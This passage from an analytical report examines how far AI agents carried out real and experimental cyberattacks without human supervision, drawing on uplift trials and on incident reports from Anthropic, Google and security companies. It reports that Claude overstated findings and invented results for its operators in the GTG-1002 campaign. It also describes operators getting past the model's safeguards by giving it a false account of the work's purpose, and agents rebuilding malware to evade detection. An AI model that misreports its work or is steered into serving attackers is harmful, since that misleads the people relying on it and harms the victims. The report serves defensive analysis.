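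Its developers then returned to the five challenges it had failed and helped it solve two of them, which raised its score to 5,700 points, enough for first place. On one challenge, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen, which the agent didn't have. A person told it to examine the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later asked it to look at more of the code. These three interventions provided direction, correction and expertise, as well as access to a file.

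The result probably overstates how much the person helped, because the developers knew which challenges to revisit and the agent got extra time on them. The agent had already tried each challenge up to three times without help, but nobody checked whether another unaided attempt would have worked.

The students using the assistant often helped it much less. Those with more experience of using AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to it, while those with little experience succeeded in 27%. The typical student sent back the output of a suggested command within 23 seconds, and students rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions. They acted much like the PentestGPT operator, and on hard challenges the less knowledgeable ones followed the assistant into dead ends. The earlier reliability calculation suggested that unskilled attackers lose little by leaving an agent unattended, and some students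 in this contest might have done better that way.

### Uplift trials

Uplift trials instead give people access to a model and measure how much they improve. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an early example with 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts. They spent an hour on hacking challenges with a search engine, then an hour on different challenges with a search engine and Meta's Llama 3 model. Practice, or easier challenges in the second hour, could therefore make the model look more helpful than it was.

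Random assignment avoids that problem. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned it to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the uplift was not statistically significant, and that participants almost never completed the harder challenges even with AI. A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, so the result doesn't prove that the uplift was zero.

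In a follow-up study, Sperisen and colleagues compared AI agents with people and concluded that the AI available in April 2026 made far more people capable of offensive hacking than the models of 2025 had, including people without special expertise. The models had improved between the two studies, but the person's role had also changed. A trial in which novices struggle to use a model can therefore badly underestimate what the same novices could do by handing the whole job to an agent.

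*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful trial for comparing assisted and unassisted work. The researchers paired 40 security testers by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI agent. All the testers had eight hours to test the same simulated network, which had an internet-facing section and internal sections behind it. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

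| | People without AI | People with the agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Runs with findings on internal machines | 3 | 13 | 0 |

The agent clearly helped the testers, but whether they improved on its work depends on the measure. The agent alone scored higher than the average person using it, but all its findings were in the outer section of the network. An attacker looking for easy flaws might do as well without a person, while one who wanted data from deep inside the network would probably do worse.

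The evidence for that second conclusion is weak because the agent ran alone only once. Seven of the 20 people who had the agent found nothing on the internal machines, so even if the agent alone had been as likely to get inside as they were, a single run would still have had a 35% chance of failing. The agent used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it seldom refused security work, so the result also may not apply to the strongest models.

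### Which kind of help matters

Yu and colleagues also classified all 1,131 occasions on which a person intervened, about one every eight and a half minutes for each tester. In 48% of them the person told the agent what to do next, and in 17% the person gave it information. Fewer than 4% pointed out an error. Another 21% restricted or stopped something the agent was doing. (An intervention could count under more than one heading.)

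These counts suggest that direction was the main kind of help, although they don't show how much each intervention helped. Some of the most valuable interventions needed little expertise. The agent working alone kept investigating one web application, where it made many findings but found no way further in. One tester who got stuck on the same application sent the agent to a different one, which was the way in for 12 of the 13 people who reached the internal machines. Another tester's agent reported that it had run out of options, but it got inside after the tester told it to keep looking. A third tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

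Expertise still mattered in some cases. Two people without AI got inside through a gateway that nobody using the agent managed to exploit. One tester suggested the gateway to the agent, which tried it, failed and got in another way. The highest individual score in the study, 158, also came from someone without AI.

The studies that gave agents help differ in which kinds they allowed:

| Study | Source of help | Direction | Correction | Expertise |
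|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gioacchini and colleagues | A person, between sub-tasks | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Zhang and colleagues | Questions written in advance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lovelace and colleagues, old version | An operator typing commands | No | No | No |
| Lin and colleagues, follow-up | Written hints | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues, second attempt | The agent's developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
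| Yu and colleagues | Security testers | Yes | Yes | Varied |

No study in the table compared agents given only direction with agents given only correction, so the best evidence on what each kind of help contributes still comes from individual cases.

### Whether the gap has closed

Nobody appears to have repeated the AutoPenBench comparison with current models, so there is no direct measurement of how the gap between assisted and unassisted agents has changed. In AutoPenBench, help tripled the success rate. In the 2026 student contest, the best agent solved 12 of 17 challenges (71%) without help and 14 (82%) with it. The smaller gain is consistent with better models needing less help, but the tasks and the helpers were different.

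On some tests, agents working alone must now succeed as often as agents with human help. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on Zero Energy, so a person could not have improved its score, though they might have made the attack faster or harder to detect. It is largely unknown how much human help would add on targets where current agents still fail.

Professional practice doesn't settle the question either. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with experience of security testing, and 85% would keep a person involved even if AI could do all the technical work. Their most common reason was control of risk and safety limits, which most criminals would care much less about. Only 41% of those who would keep a person involved cited attack decisions and understanding of the target.

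### What would show that a person adds nothing

A convincing test would use the same model, scaffold and targets for every run and randomly assign the kind of help the agent gets. The agent would work alone in one group, get only direction in another, only correction in a third, and an expert's full attention in a fourth. The targets would need to be hard enough that the agent sometimes fails. They would also need active defenders, because a person might help most by judging when the agent should limit its activity to avoid detection.

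The test would also need many more runs than any of these studies had. Suppose agents succeed about 80% of the time with or without help. With 20 runs in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 25 percentage points, so a large benefit could go unnoticed. Cutting the margin to 10 points would take about 120 runs in each group.

The agents working alone should also get extra budget equal to the cost of the person. Lin and colleagues put the cheaper version of ARTEMIS at about $18 an hour and a professional tester at $60. For an attacker facing similar prices, an hour of expert help is worth paying for only if it achieves more than three extra hours of the agent's time would, so an expert could improve every run and still not be worth hiring.

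## Recorded misuse in which people still made key decisions

Attackers decide how closely to supervise an agent. AI developers can see some of these decisions in the activity of accounts they ban, and security companies reconstruct others from what attackers leave behind in victims' networks. In the main cases they described between August 2025 and September 2026, AI systems did most of the technical work, while people chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data. Human supervision of the steps in between varied a lot.

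### The extortion case of summer 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and extort money from its owners. Anthropic tracks the criminal as GTG-2002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for people it catches abusing AI). The campaign affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, according to The Japan Times (2025).

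The agent worked inside the victims' networks instead of only writing code for the criminal to run. Anthropic calls this "vibe hacking". The criminal gives the agent a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password gives access to, and the agent works out the commands and runs them.

Anthropic has given different impressions of how much the criminal directed the work. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, said in August that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODAloop. In November, the company wrote that people had "remained very much in the loop" and directed the operations. Both can be true, because an agent can run every command while a person keeps telling it what to do next. But each description also suited its occasion, since the news in August was how much the agent had done, and in November Anthropic was contrasting the case with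 a more automated one.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic detected that second campaign in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations, including major technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

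The group had built a scaffold around Claude Code that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to separate agents. The scaffold recorded progress, so an operation could run for several days without anyone having to work out where it had stopped. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs. The operators also gave the model a false explanation of the work's purpose.

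A person began each campaign by entering a target. The agents then surveyed several targets at once without further guidance, and people returned at certain points to approve the next step. Anthropic estimated in a shorter post that each campaign had perhaps four to six critical decision points.

A person had to approve the break-in, but by then an agent had already found a weakness, written an exploit and confirmed that it would work, so the person was deciding whether to use a working exploit. Another approval covered the use of stolen credentials to reach more of the network, but Anthropic describes it inconsistently. In its overview, people authorised the use of credentials for moving between machines. In its detailed account, the agents tried the credentials on many systems by themselves, and people authorised access only to particularly sensitive ones, which is much looser control.

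People also made the final decision about which data to take and keep. In Anthropic's example, the agent had already downloaded the contents of a database and sorted them by their value as intelligence before a person reviewed its recommendations.

Anthropic published timings for two parts of the operation:

| Part of the operation | Agent's time | Person's time | What the person approved |
|---|---|---|---|
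| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | The break-in |
| Extracting data from a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | Which data to take |

The earlier calculation of how many attacks one person could supervise used the midpoints of the first row, 150 minutes and 6 minutes. If the agents took all 30 targets through the first part and five of them through the second, with every time at the midpoint of its range, the agents would have worked for 95 hours in total and the people approving their work for about four hours.

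A person who spends six minutes on a decision can read an agent's summary but can't repeat hours of its work. This was a problem for GTG-1002 because Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check every result carefully, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

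Some of these checks need a person more than others. Software can test a password by trying it, but recognising that a supposedly secret document is already public, or of no interest to an intelligence service, requires knowing what the service wants.

GTG-1002 was a human-steered workflow, but it was more automated than the extortion campaign. It had a handful of known victims, compared with at least 17 in the extortion campaign, though extortionists can be less selective about their victims than spies. Even so, an attacker can harm many organisations in a month while still directing the agent.

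### Doubts about the evidence

Many security professionals did not believe Anthropic's account, or thought it exaggerated. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes two security researchers. Kevin Beaumont criticised the company for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker, and Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt". According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US senator who had raised the alarm that he was "being played" by people who wanted regulation to work in their favour. Meta was a competitor of Anthropic, so both sides had a stake in the dispute.

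The missing indicators are the most serious of these problems. Without them, other companies could not search their own records for GTG-1002, and nobody outside Anthropic could check who was behind the attack or how much of it the agents had done. Anthropic's commercial interest is also a reason for caution, though it probably would not have disclosed its model's invented findings if it were writing only to advertise.

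Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much out of models that frustrated everyone else (TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*). His objection was reasonable in November 2025, but it is weaker now that newer models have taken over whole simulated networks by themselves, although their success can't confirm what an earlier model did. GTG-1002 also didn't need reliable agents, since it had about 30 targets and people to check the results, and few of its attempts succeeded.

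Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that other critics accepted that the attack had happened but disputed the word "autonomous". Security Affairs called the attack "hybrid" because people designed the campaign and made every strategic decision. Its article wrongly describes the operations as simulated and the model as specially trained for attack, but its point about strategy matches Anthropic's account of the approvals.

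The 80 to 90% figure is harder to defend than the list of approvals. Anthropic based it on the speed of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, several every second, which is too fast for a person, so software must have been issuing the commands. But an ordinary network scanner also sends requests faster than anyone can type, and the speed doesn't establish whether the agents did 60%, 80% or 95% of the work.

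Anthropic also uses the figure for two different things. It says the AI did 80 to 90% of the *tactical* work, and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the *total* effort. The total should include strategy, such as choosing targets, so the two percentages need not add up to 100. Anthropic can see only what happens on its own service, so its estimate would miss any work the operators did elsewhere, such as discussing targets or analysing the stolen data with other tools. The true human share could therefore be considerably higher than 20%.

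### A study of 832 banned accounts

Individual campaigns can't show what most attackers do with AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account's activity was summarised and matched to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

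They then scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding three components: how threatening the person appeared, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much damage the activity did or could have done. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

Security analysts more often multiply such components, reasoning that an attack fails if any necessary one is missing. Guru and colleagues added them so that an account would still stand out if one component was zero or unknown. In an invented example with each component scored from 0 to 10, someone with clear criminal intent (8) has used the model to write working malware (8), but investigators know of no victim (0). Multiplying the scores gives 0, while adding them gives 16 out of 30. A developer would want to catch this person before the malware reaches anyone.

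The score measures how much concern an account deserves, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Two accounts can also get the same score for very different reasons. For example, one may belong to a dangerous group that barely used the model, and the other to a beginner for whom the model did nearly everything. The rise from 33% to 56% therefore doesn't mean that successful attacks rose by the same proportion.

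Part of the rise may also come from how Anthropic finds and selects accounts. Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed. They included only accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue, and that detail may have improved over the year. Grouping scores into categories could also exaggerate the change. If many accounts initially scored just below the medium level, a rise of a few points would have moved them all up to medium.

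Guru and colleagues also conclude that more attackers are using AI, which a selected group of accounts can't establish. The change in what the accounts did is somewhat better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the scoring. From the first half of the year to the second, looking up user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The changes are modest, but they suggest that attackers increasingly used the model during break-ins as well as to prepare for them.

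The attackers' skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an account used had a similarly weak correlation (0.27). Attackers who used only a chatbot scored about the same as those who used agentic coding tools.

The skill result fits the argument that AI lets less skilled people do more, but it doesn't mean that skilled attackers are no more dangerous than beginners. An expert needs less help, which lowers the component for the model's contribution and could hide the greater danger from the expert's own abilities. Anthropic also had to judge people's skill from their activity on its service, and any errors in those judgements would weaken the correlation.

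High scores were most clearly associated with hands-on work inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used the model to move from one machine to another had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. This gap is partly due to Anthropic's scoring, which gives such techniques a lot of weight. It is more informative that only 6.5% of the accounts used the model for this purpose, while 69% used it to develop tools such as malware. Since 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, most of these attackers had an agent available but apparently did not have it run a whole intrusion.

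GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to the way its scaffold linked the stages of an attack. That probably explains part of the score, but a state-sponsored group that broke into government agencies would score high for threat and impact even if people had typed every command. The ATT&CK catalogue also has no entry for an agent that runs an attack by itself, so the study can't be used to count how many of the 832 accounts worked this way.

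Anthropic produced all of these results by scoring its own users. It selected the accounts, wrote the summaries, and designed the score. Outsiders would need the underlying records to check its judgements, and those contain private conversations and evidence about crimes. The telecoms company Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches, but Anthropic supplied the analysis, so this was not an independent check. The study also omits anyone Anthropic failed to catch and anyone who used another company's model or ran one privately, and these people probably include the most careful attackers.

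### What people kept in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was describing operations in which people rarely approved individual steps. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations, AI systems carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such operations are.

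The longest account concerns GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence bodies and drone manufacturers. It stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, and it took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

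GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, from researching targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Some agents watched for signs that security products had detected the group's malware. When a product had detected it, other agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. In the phishing operation, the human operator stepped in mainly to revise the agents' written instructions.

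A new detection rule used to force attackers to stop while somebody rewrote their tools. If agents can rewrite the tools overnight, the rule gains defenders much less time, though Anthropic says only that this is possible "at least in theory". The case also shows that automation doesn't always make an attacker easier to notice. But autonomous tools have done badly at moving quietly through a network, which is a different task from disguising malware from antivirus software.

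GTG-20006's agents had more freedom in some tasks than in others. In Anthropic's account, a person made each targeting decision when the agents ran commands in victims' networks, but scheduled jobs copied files from victims' cloud storage with no human involvement. The operators had also put a lot of their expertise into the agents' instructions beforehand.

This case has some outside support. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had published a report in July on one of GTG-20006's methods, taking over hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach particular guests. But Anthropic cites that report for the method of theft, not for how much of the work AI did. News articles such as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeat Anthropic's findings without testing them.

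The other groups kept different parts of the work for themselves:

| Group | Work that ran with little supervision | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Searching for zero-days and collecting public documents | Developed the tools, used the results and joined in some intrusions |
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Most of one theft of login tokens from more than 40 organisations | Set general goals and demanded payment |
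| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Testing websites for flaws and exploiting them | Defined the scope for each target and sought payment |
| GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist | Surveying targets and reviewing code | Chose political targets and published the data |

The ShinyHunters affiliates come closest to the unskilled attacker who gives an agent a goal and lets it do the rest. According to Anthropic, these operators often did not understand the network they had entered or know where its valuable data was, and let the agent work it out. In one case, agents did nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours. The operators had first broken into a software provider that served the victims, so the whole attack took longer than 34 hours.

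GTG-50029 got into at least 14 of its 42 targets, a higher success rate than GTG-1002, which got into a handful of 30. But political parties, media outlets and think tanks are probably easier to break into than major technology companies. The hacktivist's agents also checked findings produced by different AI models, and GTG-50020 had its agents' results re-tested before they went into a report. These attackers were beginning to automate some of the checking that GTG-1002's operators had to do themselves, though Anthropic doesn't report how well the automated checks worked.

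People still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to make money from the results. These decisions depend on what the attacker wants, and a more capable agent doesn't remove the need to make them. Making them also takes much less time than a break-in, so an attacker gains less by delegating them.

Anthropic also cautions that autonomy and harm are separate, since a person directed every step of several of the most serious compromises in its report. In its view, autonomy mainly makes attacks cheaper without changing the possible reward, so attackers can profit from victims who were not previously worth the effort. For example, if an attack on a small company brings in $500 on average, criminals won't spend $1,000 on skilled labour for it, but many would spend $50 on computing. If this is right, greater autonomy would first show up as more attacks on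 minor targets, and the worst single incidents might change much less.

### Google's six-hour case

Google's evidence comes partly from victims' networks, which its Mandiant investigators examine after a break-in. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *From Prompting to Autonomy* (8 September 2026) describes a criminal who compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The criminal took over an organisation's cloud computers and used them to attack others, so the attack traffic came from a legitimate company's addresses.

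The criminal built the system from an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the planning, building and theft all took place within the six hours. Without an operator, the agents scanned for vulnerable systems, fixed problems as they arose and changed the addresses they were using.

It is less clear who carried out the first break-in. ITPro credits AI agents with it in one place, but Riley describes the attacker breaking in and then assembling the agents. If Riley is right, a person broke in and wrote or obtained the instructions, and the agents did the repetitive work that followed. Neither account mentions anyone approving a step after the agents started.

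The theft was opportunistic, the kind of attack that best suits an unsupervised agent, and the system may have been fully autonomous in the narrow task of collecting credentials. But Google said in the same report that it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. Google probably meant complete attacks, from the first break-in onwards. The wording is confusing because Google also wrote that attackers were creating "highly autonomous systems" that could make decisions without human oversight (quoted in Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*).

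Google found that at least one group, suspected Chinese spies, had tried to go further by using its Gemini model to design a system that would carry out the early stages of an intrusion by itself. They were still trying to build it when Google disabled the accounts and other resources involved. Ten weeks later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026) reported an attack that Google did consider fully automated.

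## Attacks reported to have run without a person

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that, as of February 2026, nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a whole cyberattack by itself. The closest known case was GTG-1002, in which people stepped in only at critical decision points. The report attributes the continued need for people to agents being unreliable over long sequences of steps. Attackers still had to set the strategy, divide the operation into manageable pieces and deal with errors.

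Published reports can miss attacks that ran without a person. An agent that works alone and one that waits for human approval may run the same commands, so an investigator who sees only the victim's records may be unable to tell them apart. Good evidence of autonomy usually has to come from the attacker's computers or the company that runs the model.

According to Matthews, Google announced on 16 November that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Models had improved a great deal since February, but Google's main case also involved a task that already suited them.

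### What Google found

The announcement accompanied a new edition of Google's quarterly report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026). Google's researchers had found a server that attackers had left exposed to the internet. According to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, the server held a system that Google calls exploit_agent. It uses several AI models to turn security fixes for popular web software into attacks on the flaws they repair, which can affect anyone who has not yet installed the fixes.

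The same server held data stolen from victims. It also held scripts for later stages of an intrusion, such as guessing passwords and installing backdoors. Otto mentions one script that removed rival attackers' backdoors.

Accounts of the case differ on how much of the attack the AI carried out. Otto describes an attack that AI ran from start to finish, with no person involved. Google's own wording, which Otto quotes, is that attackers had managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Kelli Vanderlee, one of the report's four authors, also listed specific steps: finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain unauthorised access to organisations.

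An intrusion normally continues after that point. The stolen data suggests that this one did, but it doesn't show whether agents or a person took the data, or who ran the scripts. If the scripts ran in a fixed order, they were automated but not autonomous, as Mayoral-Vilches uses those terms. exploit_agent counts as autonomous in its main task, because it has to write attacks on flaws that its builder had never seen.

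Google's evidence therefore supports a claim of full autonomy for one multi-stage task, getting from a published fix to a break-in. It is weaker evidence for a fully autonomous intrusion that ends in data theft.

### Victims and attackers

Google did not disclose how many organisations the attackers had broken into, according to Matthews. Data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. A person may have chosen those sectors, or the system may have found many vulnerable sites there because they happened to use the same software. If a person chose them, the operator still made one of the decisions that attackers made themselves in most of the earlier cases.

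Craig Costello, a computer science professor at Queensland University of Technology, described the case more cautiously. He said in Information Age that the system was "set up" to get from a fix to an *attempted* break-in without a person steering each step. Such an attempt may fail, since an unattended system can launch a useless exploit as easily as a working one. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. According to Otto, most did not work and AI had probably written them. The best reason to think that some of exploit_agent's attempts succeeded is Vanderlee's statement that the attackers gained access, together with the stolen data.

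Google named no group or country. It described the attackers as Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, including one about where to enter the keys that give access to AI models. Information Age reports that a Russian speaker developed the system, operated it, or both. Criminals often share and sell tools, so the builder and the operator may be different people. Comments are also easy to fake, though an attacker careful enough to plant false ones would have been less likely to leave the server exposed.

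In September, Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack, and eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* summarised the systems Google had seen as working under human direction. Vanderlee called the November case the first example "that we identified", which allows for earlier ones that Google did not know about. By then, at least one security company had described an operation in which agents did more of the work.

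### Why this task was easier to automate

In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that finding flaws in publicly available code was one of the things AI systems did especially well. Good results on such code did not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker could not see. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

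Attacking recently fixed flaws suits the models' strengths. A fix reveals roughly where the flaw was, so the software's maintainers unintentionally give the agent direction, the kind of help that people most often gave in the experiments. Each fix is also a separate job, so an agent that loses track of what it is doing spoils only one attempt and can start again on the next fix. The same mistake in the middle of a long intrusion could ruin days of work.

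Google's case makes the February statement that nobody had reported such attacks out of date, but it doesn't show that agents have overcome their weakness at long tasks. Attackers may have found a worthwhile task short enough that this weakness didn't matter much. Tests on simulated networks are better evidence that the best models can now complete long attacks.

Attackers also have an economic reason to leave such a system unattended. Suppose it produces a working exploit for only one fix in 20. If a person spent six minutes reviewing each result, as in the earlier example, the 19 failures would waste almost two hours. Without the reviewer, the attacker would pay only for computing. The same working exploit can also succeed against many victims. Under those conditions, which the earlier calculation about a 20-step intrusion did not allow for, even an unreliable agent can be worth running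 unattended.

Google expects more of this. According to Riley, the company thinks that using models to target already-patched flaws may be more efficient for attackers than searching for zero-days.

Zero-day attacks have also increased. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers used in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. That rise can't be attributed to systems like exploit_agent, which target flaws that vendors have already fixed, because those flaws are no longer zero-days. The AI safety report also cautions that apparent increases in attacks can come from better detection.

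### When agents need only minutes

Vanderlee told Information Age that agents now achieve their objectives "in seconds and minutes". If that becomes typical, it will strengthen the argument that autonomy makes attacks faster. Six minutes of human attention added only 4% to the run in the earlier example, but it would more than double the length of a five-minute attack. One person could then keep barely two attacks going at once, compared with 26 in the earlier example. Faster agents give attackers a reason to stop supervising even if the agents become no more reliable.

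An August campaign against PaperCut, an Australian maker of print management software, shows how quickly attackers can already complete some stages of an attack. Attackers first used two flaws in PaperCut's software as zero-days. Once the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to help produce working exploits in less than a day. Another campaign began four days after disclosure and reached hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet, believes those attackers also used language models to build their exploits. According to Riley, they went from a first foothold in one victim's network to administrator rights over all of it within minutes.

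Language models also helped compile the target lists. But neither Riley nor Information Age describes the campaign as running without a person, and a human operator could have started, watched and corrected it. The campaign still has far more publicly known victims than exploit_agent, so the number of victims is a poor guide to how autonomous an attack was.

### Reports from security companies

Other companies have also described attacks as autonomous or unattended. Like Google, they sell protection against such attacks, so they have a commercial reason to make the attacks sound new and alarming. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) introduces the findings together with a Google defence product. The companies' detailed findings are often more restrained than their headlines.

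Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, reported what it called an "autonomous hacking campaign" by a Chinese-speaking attacker. The attacker used Telegram to instruct an agent running on a DeepSeek model. The agent looked for targets and their weaknesses, obtained tools and began attacks without human intervention. But Unit 42 attributed the confirmed impact to attacks a person carried out manually, so "autonomous" describes only part of the campaign.

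CloudSEK, which sells threat intelligence, described a more autonomous operation in which the operator also assigned tasks over Telegram, but a group of agents then ran the whole intrusion unattended. The agents sent back stolen passwords, cryptocurrency wallet keys, and income from cryptocurrency mining. The victims included chosen targets and systems that happened to be vulnerable.

CloudSEK's account was online by September, two months before Google announced its "first". If it is accurate, those agents completed more of an intrusion than exploit_agent is known to have done. Whether the agents were fully autonomous depends on how broad their tasks were. An operator who asks for the contents of any wallet they can find leaves the rest to them, while one who sends a new task after reading each result is steering them, even if nobody intervenes during a task.

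In July 2026, a third security company, Hunt.io, found an agent partway through an espionage operation. Its report, *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, describes the agent mapping the ministry's network by itself. The attacker's server also held ready-made attack code, scripts containing stolen passwords, and a program for keeping control of infected machines. A person had probably prepared at least some of this material. Mapping a network is an early stage of an intrusion, and a person may still take over from the agent before the theft.

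The same questions about who did what give different answers for the four cases:

| Question | exploit_agent | Unit 42's case | CloudSEK's case | Thai ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | A person | A person | A person | A person |
| Who chose the targets? | Unclear | Agent searched for them | Some chosen, some opportunistic | Probably a person |
| Who executed the steps? | AI, at least as far as entry | Agent at first, a person for the confirmed impact | Agents | Agent, for the survey |
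| Who approved the steps? | Nobody, as far as entry | Nobody for the attacks the agent began | Nobody within a task | Nobody during the survey |
| Who corrected errors? | Nobody during the automated part | Unclear | Agents, if at all | Agent, if at all |

The evidence for exploit_agent, the CloudSEK case and the Thai case came from servers that attackers had left open. Such servers help in judging autonomy because they can preserve the instructions people gave and a record of what the agents did. CloudSEK had transcripts of the agents' sessions and a history of their commands. But agents can overstate their success in transcripts, as Claude did in its reports in the GTG-1002 campaign.

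Because researchers rely on open servers for evidence, the known cases also come disproportionately from careless attackers. More careful groups may run agents in the same way without exposing the evidence, or they may supervise their agents more closely, since people who protect their servers are also likely to worry about what an unattended agent might do. The available cases can't show which is more common.

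### Tools built for autonomy

Some of the systems in Google's report could work alone but apparently did not carry out a whole attack. One intruder used CAIRN, an open-source system of several cooperating agents, against the US aerospace sector. Between late August and early October, another used a modified version of PentAGI, also open source, to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for weaknesses. According to Riley, attackers were using such tools to automate individual steps of live intrusions.

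Investigators who find traces of an autonomous tool can't conclude that the attack was autonomous, because the operator may have given the tool less freedom than its design allows.

Google also reported that a China-linked group was still building an automated system, probably for espionage (Otto). This is evidence of what the group wants, but it doesn't count as an autonomous attack.

Costello thinks well-resourced states still have the advantage in sophisticated, long-running operations against a single organisation, while AI saves smaller criminal groups the cost of hiring a specialist. The cases broadly fit this view. The attackers who gave agents the most freedom, in CloudSEK's case and Google's, seem to have been seeking money or targeting any vulnerable website. In the Thai espionage case, only the survey stage is known to have run unattended. Four cases are too few to establish a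 pattern, but they are consistent with the earlier calculations, in which autonomy worked better for opportunistic attacks and supervision worked better for hard targets.

### The work people did before the run

"No human in the loop" describes what happened after somebody started the system. Before that, people had to build or obtain exploit_agent, connect it to AI models, supply the access keys and set up a server. Somebody also wanted the stolen data. These people made fewer decisions during the attack because they had made more of them in advance.

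A decision made in advance can affect many more victims than one made during an attack. An operator who approves each break-in may refuse to attack a hospital after seeing its name, but one who tells a system to attack every vulnerable website has approved attacking the hospital without knowing it is on the list.

A count of decision points leaves out preparation time. Suppose an attacker spends 200 hours building and configuring a system that then runs without human input. If it breaks into ten organisations, each break-in has taken 20 hours of human work, and the attacker might have done better by hand, whereas with 1,000 break-ins the figure falls to 12 minutes each. Google did not disclose the number of victims, so nobody outside the company can estimate how much labour exploit_agent saved.

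With a ready-made system, the next attacker can skip most of the 200 hours. Google's report gives the "low barrier to entry" and the ease of adding new exploits as reasons to expect more attacks with these frameworks. Autonomy may therefore have its greatest effect when people start sharing working systems, rather than when someone first builds one.

The exposed server is also relevant to the argument that autonomous attacks are harder to trace. Even if nobody steps in during the run, a mistake during set-up can reveal the operation. In this case, it revealed the code, the stolen data and a clue about the language of the people involved, but not their names.

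### When OpenAI's own agents broke in

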